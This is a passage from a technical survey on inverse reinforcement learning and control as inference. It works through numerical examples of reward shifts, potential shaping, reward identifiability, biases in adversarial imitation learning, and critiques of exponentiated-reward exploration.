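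Z can be finite even if some links have positive rewards. For example, a scenic link can have a reward of 1 if the only way back has a reward of −2, because the total reward around the cycle is still negative, at −1. The largest eigenvalue is then exp(−0.5), or 0.61, at β = 1. In a network without cycles, Z is finite for any finite rewards.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every link multiplies the largest eigenvalue by exp(βc). For example, with β = 1, three loops at r = −2 give a largest eigenvalue of 0.406 before the shift, so Z is finite only if c is below 0.90. A large enough negative c makes any such model converge, but it also shifts the predictions toward routes with fewer links.

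A program may not detect that the sum diverges, because it usually solves a set of linear equations instead of adding up paths. For three loops at r = −1, the equations give 1/(1 − 1.104), or −9.6, which is meaningless because a sum of positive weights can't be negative. If the traveller can get from any junction to any other, a false solution always contains at least one negative number, so the error is easy to check for. An estimation program can run into this problem even if the sum converges at the true rewards, because it may try rewards too close to zero while searching for the best fit.

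Discounting guarantees a finite soft value, but the resulting behaviour may not be sensible. With three loops at r = −1 and γ = 0.99, the soft value of the junction is 9.87, and the traveller takes the exit about once in 19,000 visits.

Another remedy is to limit the length of the paths. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) fits the trajectory rule to demonstrations of different lengths. Its algorithm adds up the weights of all paths from one step to L steps long, where L is the length of the longest demonstration. The sum has a finite number of terms, so Z is always finite.

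When the sum would diverge without a limit on path length, the predictions depend heavily on that limit. With three loops at r = −1, the average path makes about 6 turns if the limit is 10, 41 if it is 50 and 90 if it is 100. A single unusually long demonstration can then change the predicted length of all paths.

Snoswell and colleagues also speed up the algorithm by padding every shorter demonstration to length L with steps in an extra state that has zero reward and no way out. The running time then grows in proportion to L rather than L². The padding adds nothing to any return, so it leaves the fitted reward unchanged. Adding a per-step constant c only to the original steps would change the relative weights of long and short paths, while adding it to the padding as well would give every path the same extra amount.

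### Imitation learners that stall or quit

Leaving the terminal reward at zero caused a practical problem in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a discriminator learns to estimate the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than from the agent in training, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) examined three common ways to turn D into a reward.

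| Reward per step | Sign | Effect when the terminal state gives zero |
|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | never negative | favours staying in the episode |
| ln D | never positive | favours ending the episode |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | either | favours ending early in training, when D is usually low |

Their example has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. Half of the expert's steps go from 1 to 2 and half from 2 to the goal. Half of the second agent's steps go from 1 to 2, a quarter from 2 to the goal and a quarter from 2 back to 1. Given these shares, an ideal discriminator assigns D = 1/2 to the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 to the step into the goal and D = 0 to the step back.

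With the reward −ln(1 − D), those steps earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 1.78 and the looping path 2.44. The backward step earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect the first reward again. The expert's path has the higher return only if γ is below about 0.73, so the agent's success depends on the discount factor as well as the quality of the demonstrations.

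The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 at every step. The agent saw no demonstrations and earned 0.693 per step whatever it did. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions. The constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay upright, and Hopper's score rewards survival. A good score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned what the expert wants.

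The bias was harmful on tasks that reward speed. A simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The researchers recorded 600 human demonstrations in virtual reality. With the positive reward and a terminal reward of zero, the agent completely failed to imitate the demonstrations.

They fixed this by having the discriminator score the terminal state too. They added a marker to each state's description to show whether the episode had ended, and the agent kept receiving the learned terminal reward after the end. With this change, the arm learned the tasks quickly. The change works because a constant added to the learned reward reaches every step, including those after the end, and so cancels as it does in an endless discounted problem. They could also have added the whole terminal return, γ/(1−γ) times the terminal reward, at once, but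 found this much less stable.

Snoswell and colleagues' later method keeps the terminal reward at zero and instead avoids the bias by fitting a reward whose coefficients can take either sign. The demonstrations therefore determine whether longer paths gain or lose.

### Shifts that differ from state to state

A modeller can also add a different amount on each step without changing behaviour, provided that the amounts cancel along the way. To do this, she assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

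r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 to guide a learning agent with extra rewards that don't change which behavior is best. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero at terminal states.

For example, a designer may want to encourage an agent to visit a halfway point. If she adds a reward of 3 each time the agent enters it, the agent can step in and out to collect the reward repeatedly. With shaping, she sets the potential of the halfway point to 3 and all others to zero. Without discounting, the agent gains 3 on entering and loses 3 on leaving, so going back and forth adds nothing to its total reward.

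Along any path from s₀ that reaches a terminal state after T steps, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the path starts. The same is true in an endless problem if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. If the modeller cuts a path off at a nonterminal state, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, so shaping can change the relative weights of truncated paths.

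Softmax choices stay the same because shaping lowers every soft Q-value in state s by Φ(s). To check this, replace Q(s, a) by Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V(s) by V(s) − Φ(s) in the soft Bellman equation. The right-hand side becomes

r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γ E[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The agent compares actions within one state, and those actions all lose the same amount. Replacing the log-sum with a maximum in the same calculation proves the result for Boltzmann rationality.

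Under the trajectory rule, if the starting state is random and Z sums the weights of paths from all starting states, as it does in Snoswell and colleagues' model, shaping changes the predicted distribution of starting states unless they all have the same potential. This happens because shaping multiplies the weight of every path from s₀ by exp(−βΦ(s₀)). The probabilities of different paths from a given starting state do not change.

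Shaping also can't make a divergent sum converge in a route choice model. Without discounting, it multiplies row i of M by exp(−βΦ(i)) and column j by exp(βΦ(j)), which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. The potential moves reward between links without changing the total reward around any loop.

A constant c added to each step's reward can sometimes be written as a potential too. In an endless discounted problem, giving every state the potential −c/(1−γ) adds exactly c to each step. With a terminal state, that potential breaks the rule that Φ must be zero at the end. If there is no discounting and every path from a given state takes the same number of steps to finish, a potential of −c times the number of steps remaining works instead. It doesn't work for the traveller, whose two routes take two and four steps, because the starting state would need potentials of −2c and −4c at once.

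### What one agent's choices leave open

Potential shaping accounts for nearly all the additive freedom that remains when an observer knows the policy, the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the temperature. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this freedom for an agent with an entropy bonus. Given any policy that takes every action with positive probability, choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function produces that policy with v as its soft value:

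r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The observed choices determine the first term but do not restrict v. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 unknown values. The four probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy provides only 30 independent numbers. The remaining 10 are the values of v, one for each state.

Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for rewards that may also depend on the next state, for both Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. The policy then determines the reward except for potential shaping and one other kind of change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. For example, a fair coin toss that gives a reward of 4 or 0 and one that gives 10 or −6 both average 2, so agents who follow these rules treat them alike.

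Some questions have the same answer for every reward that fits. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) set the temperature to 1 and show that an analyst can use ln π(a|s) as the reward to calculate the difference in expected return between two policies. This works because shaping changes the expected return from a given starting state s₀ by −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so the difference stays the same.

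For other questions the analyst has to pick one reward, usually by a normalisation such as setting the reward of one reference action to zero in every state. A two-room example shows what can go wrong. In either room, an agent can press button A, which takes it to room A, or button B, which takes it to room B. Its discount factor is 0.9, β is 1, and it presses A 71.1% of the time in both rooms. Two explanations fit equally well:

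- The agent likes room A and earns 1 for every step that it begins there.
- The agent likes button A and earns 0.9 every time it presses it.

Setting Φ to 1 in room A and 0 in room B turns the first reward into the second. An analyst who assigns zero reward to button B in both rooms must choose the second explanation, even if the agent likes the room. This makes no difference while the agent's circumstances stay the same, because always pressing A is worth 9 more than always pressing B from either room under both rewards. The two explanations lead to different predictions when those circumstances change.

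| Circumstances | Presses A if it likes room A | Presses A if it likes button A |
|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| Less patient agent, γ = 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.711 |
| Buttons lead to the opposite rooms, γ = 0.9 | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| Last choice before a known deadline, γ = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.711 |

### Recovering the reward up to a constant

Comparing agents that have the same reward but different values of γ can also distinguish between the explanations in the table. Let b be the extra reward for beginning a step in room A and let a be the extra reward for pressing button A. The log-odds of pressing A are then a + γb. If an agent with γ = 0.9 has log-odds of 0.9, then a + 0.9b = 0.9. If a second agent with γ = 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5, then a + 0.5b = 0.5. The only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, so the extra reward is for being in the room and not for pressing the button.

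Cao and colleagues generalise this idea to two agents with the same reward function and a known temperature, but with different discount factors or transition probabilities. If the two problems meet a condition called "value-distinguishing", the observer either recovers the reward up to a single constant added everywhere or finds that no reward fits both agents. Each policy alone leaves the reward free to change by a potential. The condition requires that no potential that varies between states in the first problem has the same effect on every reward as some potential in the second.

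Different discount factors alone do not guarantee this. The agents' actions also have to influence future states in enough different ways. Suppose someone chooses a drink every day and the weather changes regardless of what she chooses. Enjoying sunny days more raises the Q-values of all drinks equally, whatever her discount factor, so watching two such people with different discount factors will never reveal how much they enjoy the sun. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors are always enough in one class of problems, in which the state responds linearly to actions and the reward is quadratic.

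Adding the remaining constant to every reward in an endless discounted problem doesn't change the choice probabilities, so observing more choices in such problems can't recover it. The observer needs to know the reward or the value in at least one state. For example, a terminal state with a known reward of zero determines the constant.

With limited data, the precision of the estimate also depends on how different the two problems are. In the two-room example, b equals the difference between the agents' log-odds divided by the difference between their discount factors. With 10,000 observed choices from each agent and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the standard error of b is about 0.08. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it is about 3, which makes the estimate useless even though the theorem still applies. Cao and colleagues warn about this and suggest checking how sensitive the underlying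 linear equations are to small errors.

Changing the environment rather than the discount factor requires the further assumption that each action earns the same average immediate reward in both environments. This assumption can fail if the reward depends on what happens next. In the coin example, the gambles paying 4 or 0 and 10 or −6 both average 2 while the coin is fair, but they average 3 and 6 if the chance of winning rises to 75%. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state in any way, the data from the first environment place no limit on the average reward in the second wherever the transition probabilities have changed. They suggest that data from several environments should reduce the ambiguity, but they do not prove that it recovers the reward up to a constant.

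A deadline can serve the same purpose as the second agent. The agent's final choice depends only on immediate reward, while its earlier choices also depend on what comes later. In the last row of the table, the agent that likes the room is indifferent at its final choice because it will not be there to enjoy the room. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) proved necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering the reward in problems without chance, and gave efficient algorithms to test whether a problem meets them. Cao and colleagues explain that this analysis assumes a fixed horizon and a reward function that stays the same from step to step.

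Cao and colleagues extend the result to problems where chance affects the next state, with any known terminal reward. In one simple case without chance, the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state within d steps. A horizon of d + 1 steps is then enough to recover the reward up to a constant. In the two-room example, d is 1, so two choices before the deadline are enough, given enough repetitions to estimate the probabilities. The ambiguity remains if the agent's possible action sequences don't vary enough in how long they keep it in each state.

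An observer with only one agent and no deadline can instead assume that reward depends on the state and not on the action. In the two-room example, this rules out a liking for the button, so log-odds of 0.9 imply that room A is worth 1 more than room B. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if the observed choice probabilities satisfy a set of equations, so an observer can sometimes use the data to refute the assumption. That is impossible in the two-room example, because an agent that likes the button behaves exactly as if it liked the room.

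## Treating exponentiated reward as a probability of optimality

The trajectory rule weights each sequence of states and actions by exp(β × return). Machine learning researchers often derive these weights through control as inference, a method that treats the exponential of a reward as a probability and then chooses actions by statistical inference. They use it mostly because algorithms for inference in large probabilistic models already exist. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out the method for problems with a fixed number of steps. To keep the formulas short, let β be 1.

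### From rewards to a policy

Levine attaches an artificial variable O to every step. It equals 1 if the step is "optimal" and 0 otherwise, and the reward sets its probability:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).

Nobody observes O. The modeller assumes that it equals 1 at every step and infers from this which actions the agent probably took.

A program could answer this by trial and error. It picks actions at random and tosses a biased coin after each step, with probability exp(r) of heads. At the first tail it throws the whole sequence away. A step with zero reward always survives the toss, a step with a reward of −1 survives 37% of the time, and a step with a reward of −5 survives less than 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sequence among the survivors is proportional to

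[probability of its chance events] × exp(sum of its rewards),

which is the trajectory rule.

Most sequences would end up in the bin, so Levine calculates the survival probabilities directly, working backward from the last step. The "backward message" for an action in a state is the probability that O equals 1 from that step to the end. (Levine's symbol for a message is β, which has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.)

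Suppose a driver can take a toll road, which costs 1, or a free road. The toll road leads to a junction whose two exits cost 0 and 1. The free road leads to one whose exits cost 1 and 3. The costs are negative rewards, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. At the last step, the message for each exit is exp(r). This gives 1 and 0.368 for the exits from the toll road, and 0.368 and 0.050 for those from the free road.
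2. Averaging over the exits gives each junction's message, 0.684 and 0.209. A plain average assumes that the driver was equally likely to take either exit before the modeller conditioned on O.
3. Multiplying by exp(r) for the road itself gives 0.684 × 0.368 = 0.252 for the toll road and 0.209 × 1 = 0.209 for the free road. If a road led to one of several junctions by chance, the program would first average their messages.
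4. Dividing each road's message by the sum of the two gives the policy. The driver takes the toll road with probability 0.546.

The logarithms of the messages behave like the soft Q-values and soft values of the earlier sections. Multiplying messages adds their logarithms, so an action's value is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Summing messages over actions and taking the logarithm gives the log-sum.

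Levine leaves the uniform prior over actions out of the formulas because it multiplies every message by the same constant. This doesn't change the policy if every state offers the same number of actions. Otherwise, averaging over actions, which keeps the prior, gives a different policy from summing over them. If the toll road's junction gains a third exit, also costing 1, averaging lowers the junction's message to 0.579 and the probability of the toll road from 0.546 to 0.505. Summing raises that probability to 0.605. The sum matches the soft Bellman equation, in which adding an action never lowers a state's value. A modeller who wants another prior can keep the sums and add the logarithm of each action's prior probability to its reward.

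### The zero point of the reward

A probability can't exceed 1, so p(O = 1) = exp(r) is valid only if r is never positive. For an option with a reward of 2, p(O = 1) would be 7.389 and p(O = 0) would be −6.389. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, satisfy this condition by starting from costs that are never negative. If the reward has an upper bound, Levine proposes subtracting the maximum.

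The table applies this to the opening example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a uniform prior over the three options.

| Subtracted from each reward | p(O = 1) for each option | Average p(O = 1) | Posterior over options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2.718, 7.389 | 3.70, so not a probability | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.135, 0.368, 1 | 0.50 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |
| 5 | 0.007, 0.018, 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |

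Subtracting 5 is as legitimate as subtracting 2, since either makes every reward zero or less. The coin-tossing program would keep half its draws after subtracting 2 and one in forty after subtracting 5, so how often the agent is "optimal" depends on which number the modeller subtracts. Only the ratios between the options are the same either way, so the draws the program kept would have the same mix of options.

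Always subtracting exactly the maximum reward would remove the arbitrary choice of constant, but p(O = 1) would still be a poor measure of performance. The best option would have p(O = 1) = 1 however poor it is. The average also depends on the inverse temperature. In the example, it falls from 0.91 at β = 0.1 to 0.34 at β = 5, even though the agent gets better at picking the best option. The probability that O equals 1 every time also shrinks as the number of choices grows, reaching about 10⁻³⁰ if an agent faces the same three options 100 times.

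Over several steps, the constant has to reach every path equally often, for the reasons given in the discussion of per-step shifts.

The constant also stops cancelling if the modeller conditions on O = 0. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, do this to train a robot's policy, pulling it toward the policy inferred from O = 1 and pushing it away from the one inferred from O = 0. In the three-option example, conditioning on O = 0 gives probabilities of 0.578, 0.422 and 0 if the modeller subtracted 2, so the best option is never chosen. Subtracting 5 instead gives 0.340, 0.336 and 0.325, which is close to uniform.

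Kobayashi and Yoshizawa subtract the largest reward from the reward for a single step. To do the same for future returns, they would need C, the largest value of any state, which they describe as "generally unknown". They remove C by multiplying the training loss by 1 − exp((V − C)/τ), where V is the value of the current state. The algebra then leaves only the difference between Q and V. The multiplier is larger in states with low values, so it also gives those states more weight in training.

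### Rewards without a known maximum

Some rewards have no maximum to subtract. If a slot machine's payout includes normally distributed noise, subtracting any constant still leaves some chance of a positive reward. Even when a reward is bounded, the modeller may not know the bound and may have to estimate it from data.

Suppose a modeller has seen rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and subtracts 2 from each before exponentiating. If a fourth option then appears with a reward of 4, its exp(r − 2) is 7.389, which is too large to be a probability. Subtracting either 4 or 2 from all four rewards still gives the right posterior after normalization, with 0.112 for the option worth 2 and 0.831 for the new one. Capping the new value at 1, or subtracting 4 from the new reward only, wrongly makes the options worth 2 and 4 equally likely, at 0.40 each.

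The calculation still works when exp(r) exceeds 1 because it doesn't require exp(r) to be a probability. Levine points out that the modeller can replace the probability with an unnormalised potential, a positive weight whose values don't have to sum to 1. The potential equals exp(r) when O = 1, and its value when O = 0 doesn't matter because the modeller always conditions on O = 1. The modeller can then drop O and attach the weight exp(r) directly to each state and action, as Ziebart did in an earlier formulation of the same model. The algorithm is the same either way, so Levine treats the choice as one of notation.

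The weights must still have a finite total. A finite menu with finite, known rewards always meets this requirement. For actions on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, Ito and Kashima assume that the corresponding integral is finite, and note that this holds when the costs are bounded and the range of actions has a finite size. Random rewards can violate the requirement even on a small menu. If an option's reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 or more, the average of exp(r) is infinite even though the average reward is finite.

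### A likelihood that stays below one

A modeller who wants O to have a proper probability for every possible reward can use the logistic function instead:

p(O = 1 | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r)).

This is always between 0 and 1, but it is no longer shift-invariant. The table shows the effect of adding a constant to rewards of 0, 1 and 2, again with a uniform prior.

| Constant added | Average p(O = 1) | Posterior over options |
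|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.024 | 0.093, 0.249, 0.658 |
| −2 | 0.296 | 0.134, 0.303, 0.563 |
| 0 | 0.704 | 0.237, 0.346, 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.332, 0.334, 0.334 |

When all the rewards are very negative, the logistic function is almost the same as exp(r), so the posterior is close to softmax. When the rewards are all large and positive, every option has a probability of optimality near 1, so conditioning on O = 1 hardly distinguishes between the options.

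Raising β under this rule only separates the options worth more than zero from those worth less. It never makes the agent settle on the best option, whereas raising β under softmax does. At β = 10, the options worth 1 and 2 both have p(O = 1) of almost exactly 1, so each has a posterior probability of 0.40.

The logistic rule also changes how rewards combine over time. Under exp(r), two steps with rewards of 2 and −2 have the same weight as two steps with rewards of 0, because only the total matters. Under the logistic function, the probability that O equals 1 at both steps is 0.105 for the uneven pair and 0.25 for the even one. An agent that conditions on O being 1 at every step therefore prefers steady rewards to variable ones with the same total. The logistic form is suitable only if the modeller wants this preference and the reward scale has a meaningful zero.

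### A comparison on drifting slot machines

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) compares the two likelihoods on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several slot-machine arms. Each arm has a hidden value that drifts from step to step, and each payout equals that value plus noise. The agent knows how fast each arm's value drifts and how noisy its payouts are. For each arm, it tracks an estimate of the value and a variance that measures its uncertainty. This variance grows while the agent doesn't pull the arm.

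A good agent should sometimes pull an arm that doesn't look best, to learn about it. Exploring it this way is worthwhile if the agent is uncertain because the arm's value has drifted, but much less so if it is uncertain because the payouts are noisy. Piray proves that the ideal bonus for exploring an arm never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases.

Under both likelihoods, the agent scores each arm by adding an exploration bonus to its estimated value, then pulls the arm with the highest score. Piray calls the logistic version CAUSE. The next table shows regret, the discounted reward that an agent loses by not pulling the best arm. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated runs with four arms, 200 steps and a discount factor of 0.95.

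| What differs between the arms | Exponential likelihood | Never explores | Logistic likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and noise | 163.81 | 59.47 | 39.18 |
| Mainly noise | 196.91 | 84.53 | 74.04 |
| Mainly drift | 551.35 | 323.29 | 103.30 |

The exponential agent does worse in every case than an agent that simply pulls the arm with the highest estimate.

Piray attributes this to the noise cancelling out, not to the improper probability, and calls exceeding one "harmless for the inference itself". If an arm has hidden value x and noise variance s, the average of exp(r) over its next payout is exp(x) × exp(s/2). The second factor is the same for every x, so it cancels when the agent normalises its beliefs about x. The drift variance cancels from the message about future steps in the same way. The remaining bonus is the agent's variance for the arm divided by 1 − γ, so uncertainty from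 drift and uncertainty from noise count equally. Under the logistic function, noise flattens the relation between x and O, so the bonus shrinks for noisy arms.

That explanation is right about the algebra, but it can't account for the size of the failure. Piray also tested a standard method that adds two standard deviations to each estimate. This method ignores the source of the uncertainty too, yet its regret was 47.36, 100.13 and 139.48 in the three cases, far below the exponential agent's.

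The amount of exploration must also matter, and it depends on the scale of the reward. For an arm with a variance of 25, the simulated agents' starting value, the exponential bonus is 25/0.05, or 500, even though the arm's value is typically within 5 or 10 of the average. The logistic bonus is about 4, because it grows with the standard deviation when the variance is large. Dividing rewards by a temperature τ inside the exponential would also divide its bonus by τ, so a temperature of 100 would reduce it to 5. Piray's figures show that the exponential likelihood fails badly at τ = 1, but they don't show how it would do at a better scale.

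In the original derivation of the logistic score, the bonus includes a factor that falls as an arm's estimated value rises, so adding a constant to every reward would change how much the agent explores. Piray replaces this factor with ½, its average when estimates are spread evenly around zero. The final score is again an estimate plus a bonus that doesn't depend on the zero point of the reward scale, so CAUSE gets its shift invariance from this substitution rather than from the likelihood.

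### Optimism about chance events

Conditioning on success also explains why the trajectory rule in the earlier gamble problem described an agent that expects to be lucky. A fair coin toss with a reward of 0 or 2 has an average reward of 1, but the message for taking the gamble is the average of exp(0) and exp(2), which is 4.19. Its logarithm is 1.43, so the gamble has the same value under this method as a certain reward of 1.43.

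The gamble paid 2 in 88% of the draws that the coin-tossing program kept, only because the program discarded more of the losses. Levine describes this as an agent that has some control over chance but incurs a penalty for using it. Increasing the coin's chance of winning from 50% to 88% would raise the average reward to 1.76. Subtracting the penalty of 0.33, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered coins, leaves 1.43.

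The degree of optimism depends on the unit of reward because the penalty doesn't scale with that unit. The last column of this table converts the values back to the original units.

| Prizes | Average | Value under the method | In original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.05 |
| 0 or 2 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0 or 20 | 10 | 19.3 | 1.93 |

The method values a gamble at close to its average outcome when rewards are small and close to its best outcome when they are large. Ito and Kashima's analysis explains this pattern by showing that, to a first approximation, the value is the gamble's mean plus β/2 times its variance. Multiplying every reward by k multiplies the mean by k but the variance by k². Scaling rewards up to make the agent more decisive therefore also makes it more risk-seeking.

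The method gives bad outcomes little weight. A fair coin toss between rewards of 2 and −100 has an average of −49, but the method values it at 1.31. However large the loss, the toss's value is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69, below that of a certain reward of 2. An agent choosing between this toss and a certain reward of 1 picks the toss 58% of the time.

Discounting can make choice probabilities depend on the constant subtracted from rewards. Levine treats a discount factor γ as a probability 1 − γ that each step ends in an absorbing state with zero reward. Once the modeller has subtracted the maximum reward from every reward, zero is the highest possible reward, so ending early counts as a good outcome. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent chooses between two actions with no immediate reward, which lead to states worth −1 and −3 if the process continues. The agent takes the better action with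 probability 0.75. If another 2 is subtracted from both states' values but the absorbing state stays at zero, this probability falls to 0.58. Under the ordinary soft Bellman equation, it is 0.86 in both cases.

### Keeping the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy lets the method adjust the agent's actions but not the coin's probabilities. The modeller considers only the distributions over sequences that an agent could produce given the true probabilities of every chance event, and looks for the one closest to the exact posterior rather than using the posterior itself. Statisticians call this variational inference. The closest distribution is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of the two distributions.

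The derivation is short. Both distributions contain the same probabilities for the chance events, so these cancel in the difference of logarithms. What remains, with its sign reversed, is

E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) − ln π(a_t|s_t))],

the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy at each step. The policy that maximises this follows the maximum causal entropy rule, which averages over next states in the ordinary way. The fair toss between 0 and 2 is worth 1 again, and the toss between 2 and −100 is worth −49.

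If the environment is deterministic, an agent could produce the exact posterior, and the two methods agree. Otherwise, the variational objective is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that O equals 1 at every step. For the first coin toss, the bound is 1 and the true value is 1.43. Levine admits that the fix is "a bit unsatisfying", because the modeller no longer just writes down a probabilistic model and conditions on the evidence.

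Ito and Kashima show that the two methods belong to one family. They replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable parameter, η. The variational policy is the limit as η goes to 0, and the exact posterior is the limit as η goes to −1. Positive values of η make the agent cautious. At η = 1, for example, the toss between 0 and 2 is worth 0.57. When the dynamics are deterministic, every value of η gives the same policy, so the agent's own randomising doesn't count as risk.

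Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, also fix the dynamics to avoid risk-seeking. They compare control as inference with active inference, a theory from neuroscience that has no optimality variable. Active inference puts the reward in the agent's prior over what it will observe, so the agent expects to see what it likes and acts to bring it about. Because a prior must sum to one, a constant added to every reward cancels, and the reward needs no upper bound as long as the sum of the exponentiated rewards is finite.

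Taken literally, the printed formula for this prior exponentiates the reward twice, because it makes the prior's logarithm proportional to exp(r). The prior itself is probably meant to be proportional to exp(r), since the paper later treats its logarithm as a measure of reward. The two approaches also differ in how agents explore. Active inference rewards an agent for observations that reduce its uncertainty, while control as inference only encourages it to randomise.

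### Whether O means that an action is optimal

The discussion so far assumes the reward function is known. Often an agent has to learn the rewards, and then "probability that the action is optimal" has an ordinary meaning that doesn't depend on exp(r). O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that control as inference calculates something else under the same name.

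In the example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and every action other than 1 and 2 gives slightly less than 1. The only unknown is the reward for action 2, which is either always 2 or always −2, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. Actions 1 and 2 therefore each have a probability of one half of being optimal, and the others are certainly not optimal.

These algorithms apply the exponential to the expected rewards. In an example with ten actions, the eight inferior ones each give a reward of 0.9.

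| Action | Probability that it is optimal | Probability under exponentiated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.043 |
| The other eight together | 0 | 0.841 |

The agent mostly takes actions that it knows to be inferior, and waits 23 rounds on average before it tries the one action it could learn from. With a hundred actions it would wait about 245. Changing the scale of the reward doesn't help, because action 2 has the lowest expected reward. Softmax can therefore never choose it with probability greater than one in ten, and a larger β lowers that probability.

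O'Donoghue and colleagues define O as the event that an action really is optimal, and calculate its probability from the agent's beliefs about the environment. An agent can act on these probabilities through Thompson sampling (1933), in which it draws one possible environment from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best there. In the example, it tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it learns which environment it is in. Its expected regret is 2, compared with 1.5 for the best possible strategy, which is to try action 2 immediately.

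Thompson sampling can require too much computation in large problems. For these problems, O'Donoghue and colleagues modify the exponentiated-reward framework into an algorithm called K-learning, which has proven performance guarantees and is closely related to Thompson sampling.

The optimism that made the coin toss look too good can be useful here, and Ito and Kashima mention that risk-seeking can help an agent explore. If the agent averages exp(r) over the two possible environments instead of exponentiating the average reward, the weight of action 2 rises from 1 to 3.76 and its probability from 0.043 to 0.144. At β = 2 the probability is 0.33. A gamble is worth more than its average when the agent can remember and use the result, but averaging exp(r) alone gives the same extra weight to a coin that is tossed afresh every time.

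Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, found that even the true probability of optimality can mislead an agent if it considers one state at a time. They use a chain of L states. In each state, the agent can leave with zero reward or move right for a tiny negative reward, and the last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best plan is to move right all the way if the final reward is 1 and to leave at once if it is −1, so moving right is optimal with probability one half in every state. An agent that acts on this probability moves right half the time in each state. With 20 states, it must move right 19 times in a row to reach the end, which takes about half a million attempts.

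No optimal plan moves right a few times and then leaves. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore define a state and action as optimal only if the action is optimal in that state and the agent took only optimal actions to get there. An agent that has already moved right once can then choose its next action as if the chain's reward were 1, so it keeps going.

| Rule | Expected attempts to reach the last state |
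|---|---|
| Best possible strategy | 1 |
| Exponentiated reward | grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| Probability of optimality, one state at a time | grows at least as fast as 2^L |
| Probability of optimality, given optimal actions so far | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |

Both groups of critics accept that algorithms based on exponentiated reward work well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. Under their objection, Levine's derivation is still a valid way to calculate a softmax policy for a known reward, but the result can't be read as a degree of belief. For example, if the rewards are known to be 0, 1 and 2, the third option is optimal with probability 1, and neither shifting nor scaling the rewards changes that. Control as inference instead gives it a probability of 0.665, which changes with the scale of the rewards.

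Tarbouriech and colleagues propose a replacement, VAPOR, that removes this dependence on scale. Computing their probability of optimality exactly is usually infeasible, so VAPOR approximates it by maximising an upper bound on the expected value of the optimal policy. In the bound, each state-action pair contributes its expected reward plus σ√(−2 ln P), where σ measures the agent's uncertainty about the reward and P is the probability that the pair is optimal. The second term comes from minimising σ²/(2τ) − τ ln P over a temperature τ, which gives τ = σ/√(−2 ln P). Each pair therefore has its own temperature, which depends on the agent's uncertainty. Doubling every reward doubles σ, the temperatures and the whole bound, so the policy stays the same.

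## What bounds on the reward imply for choice probabilities

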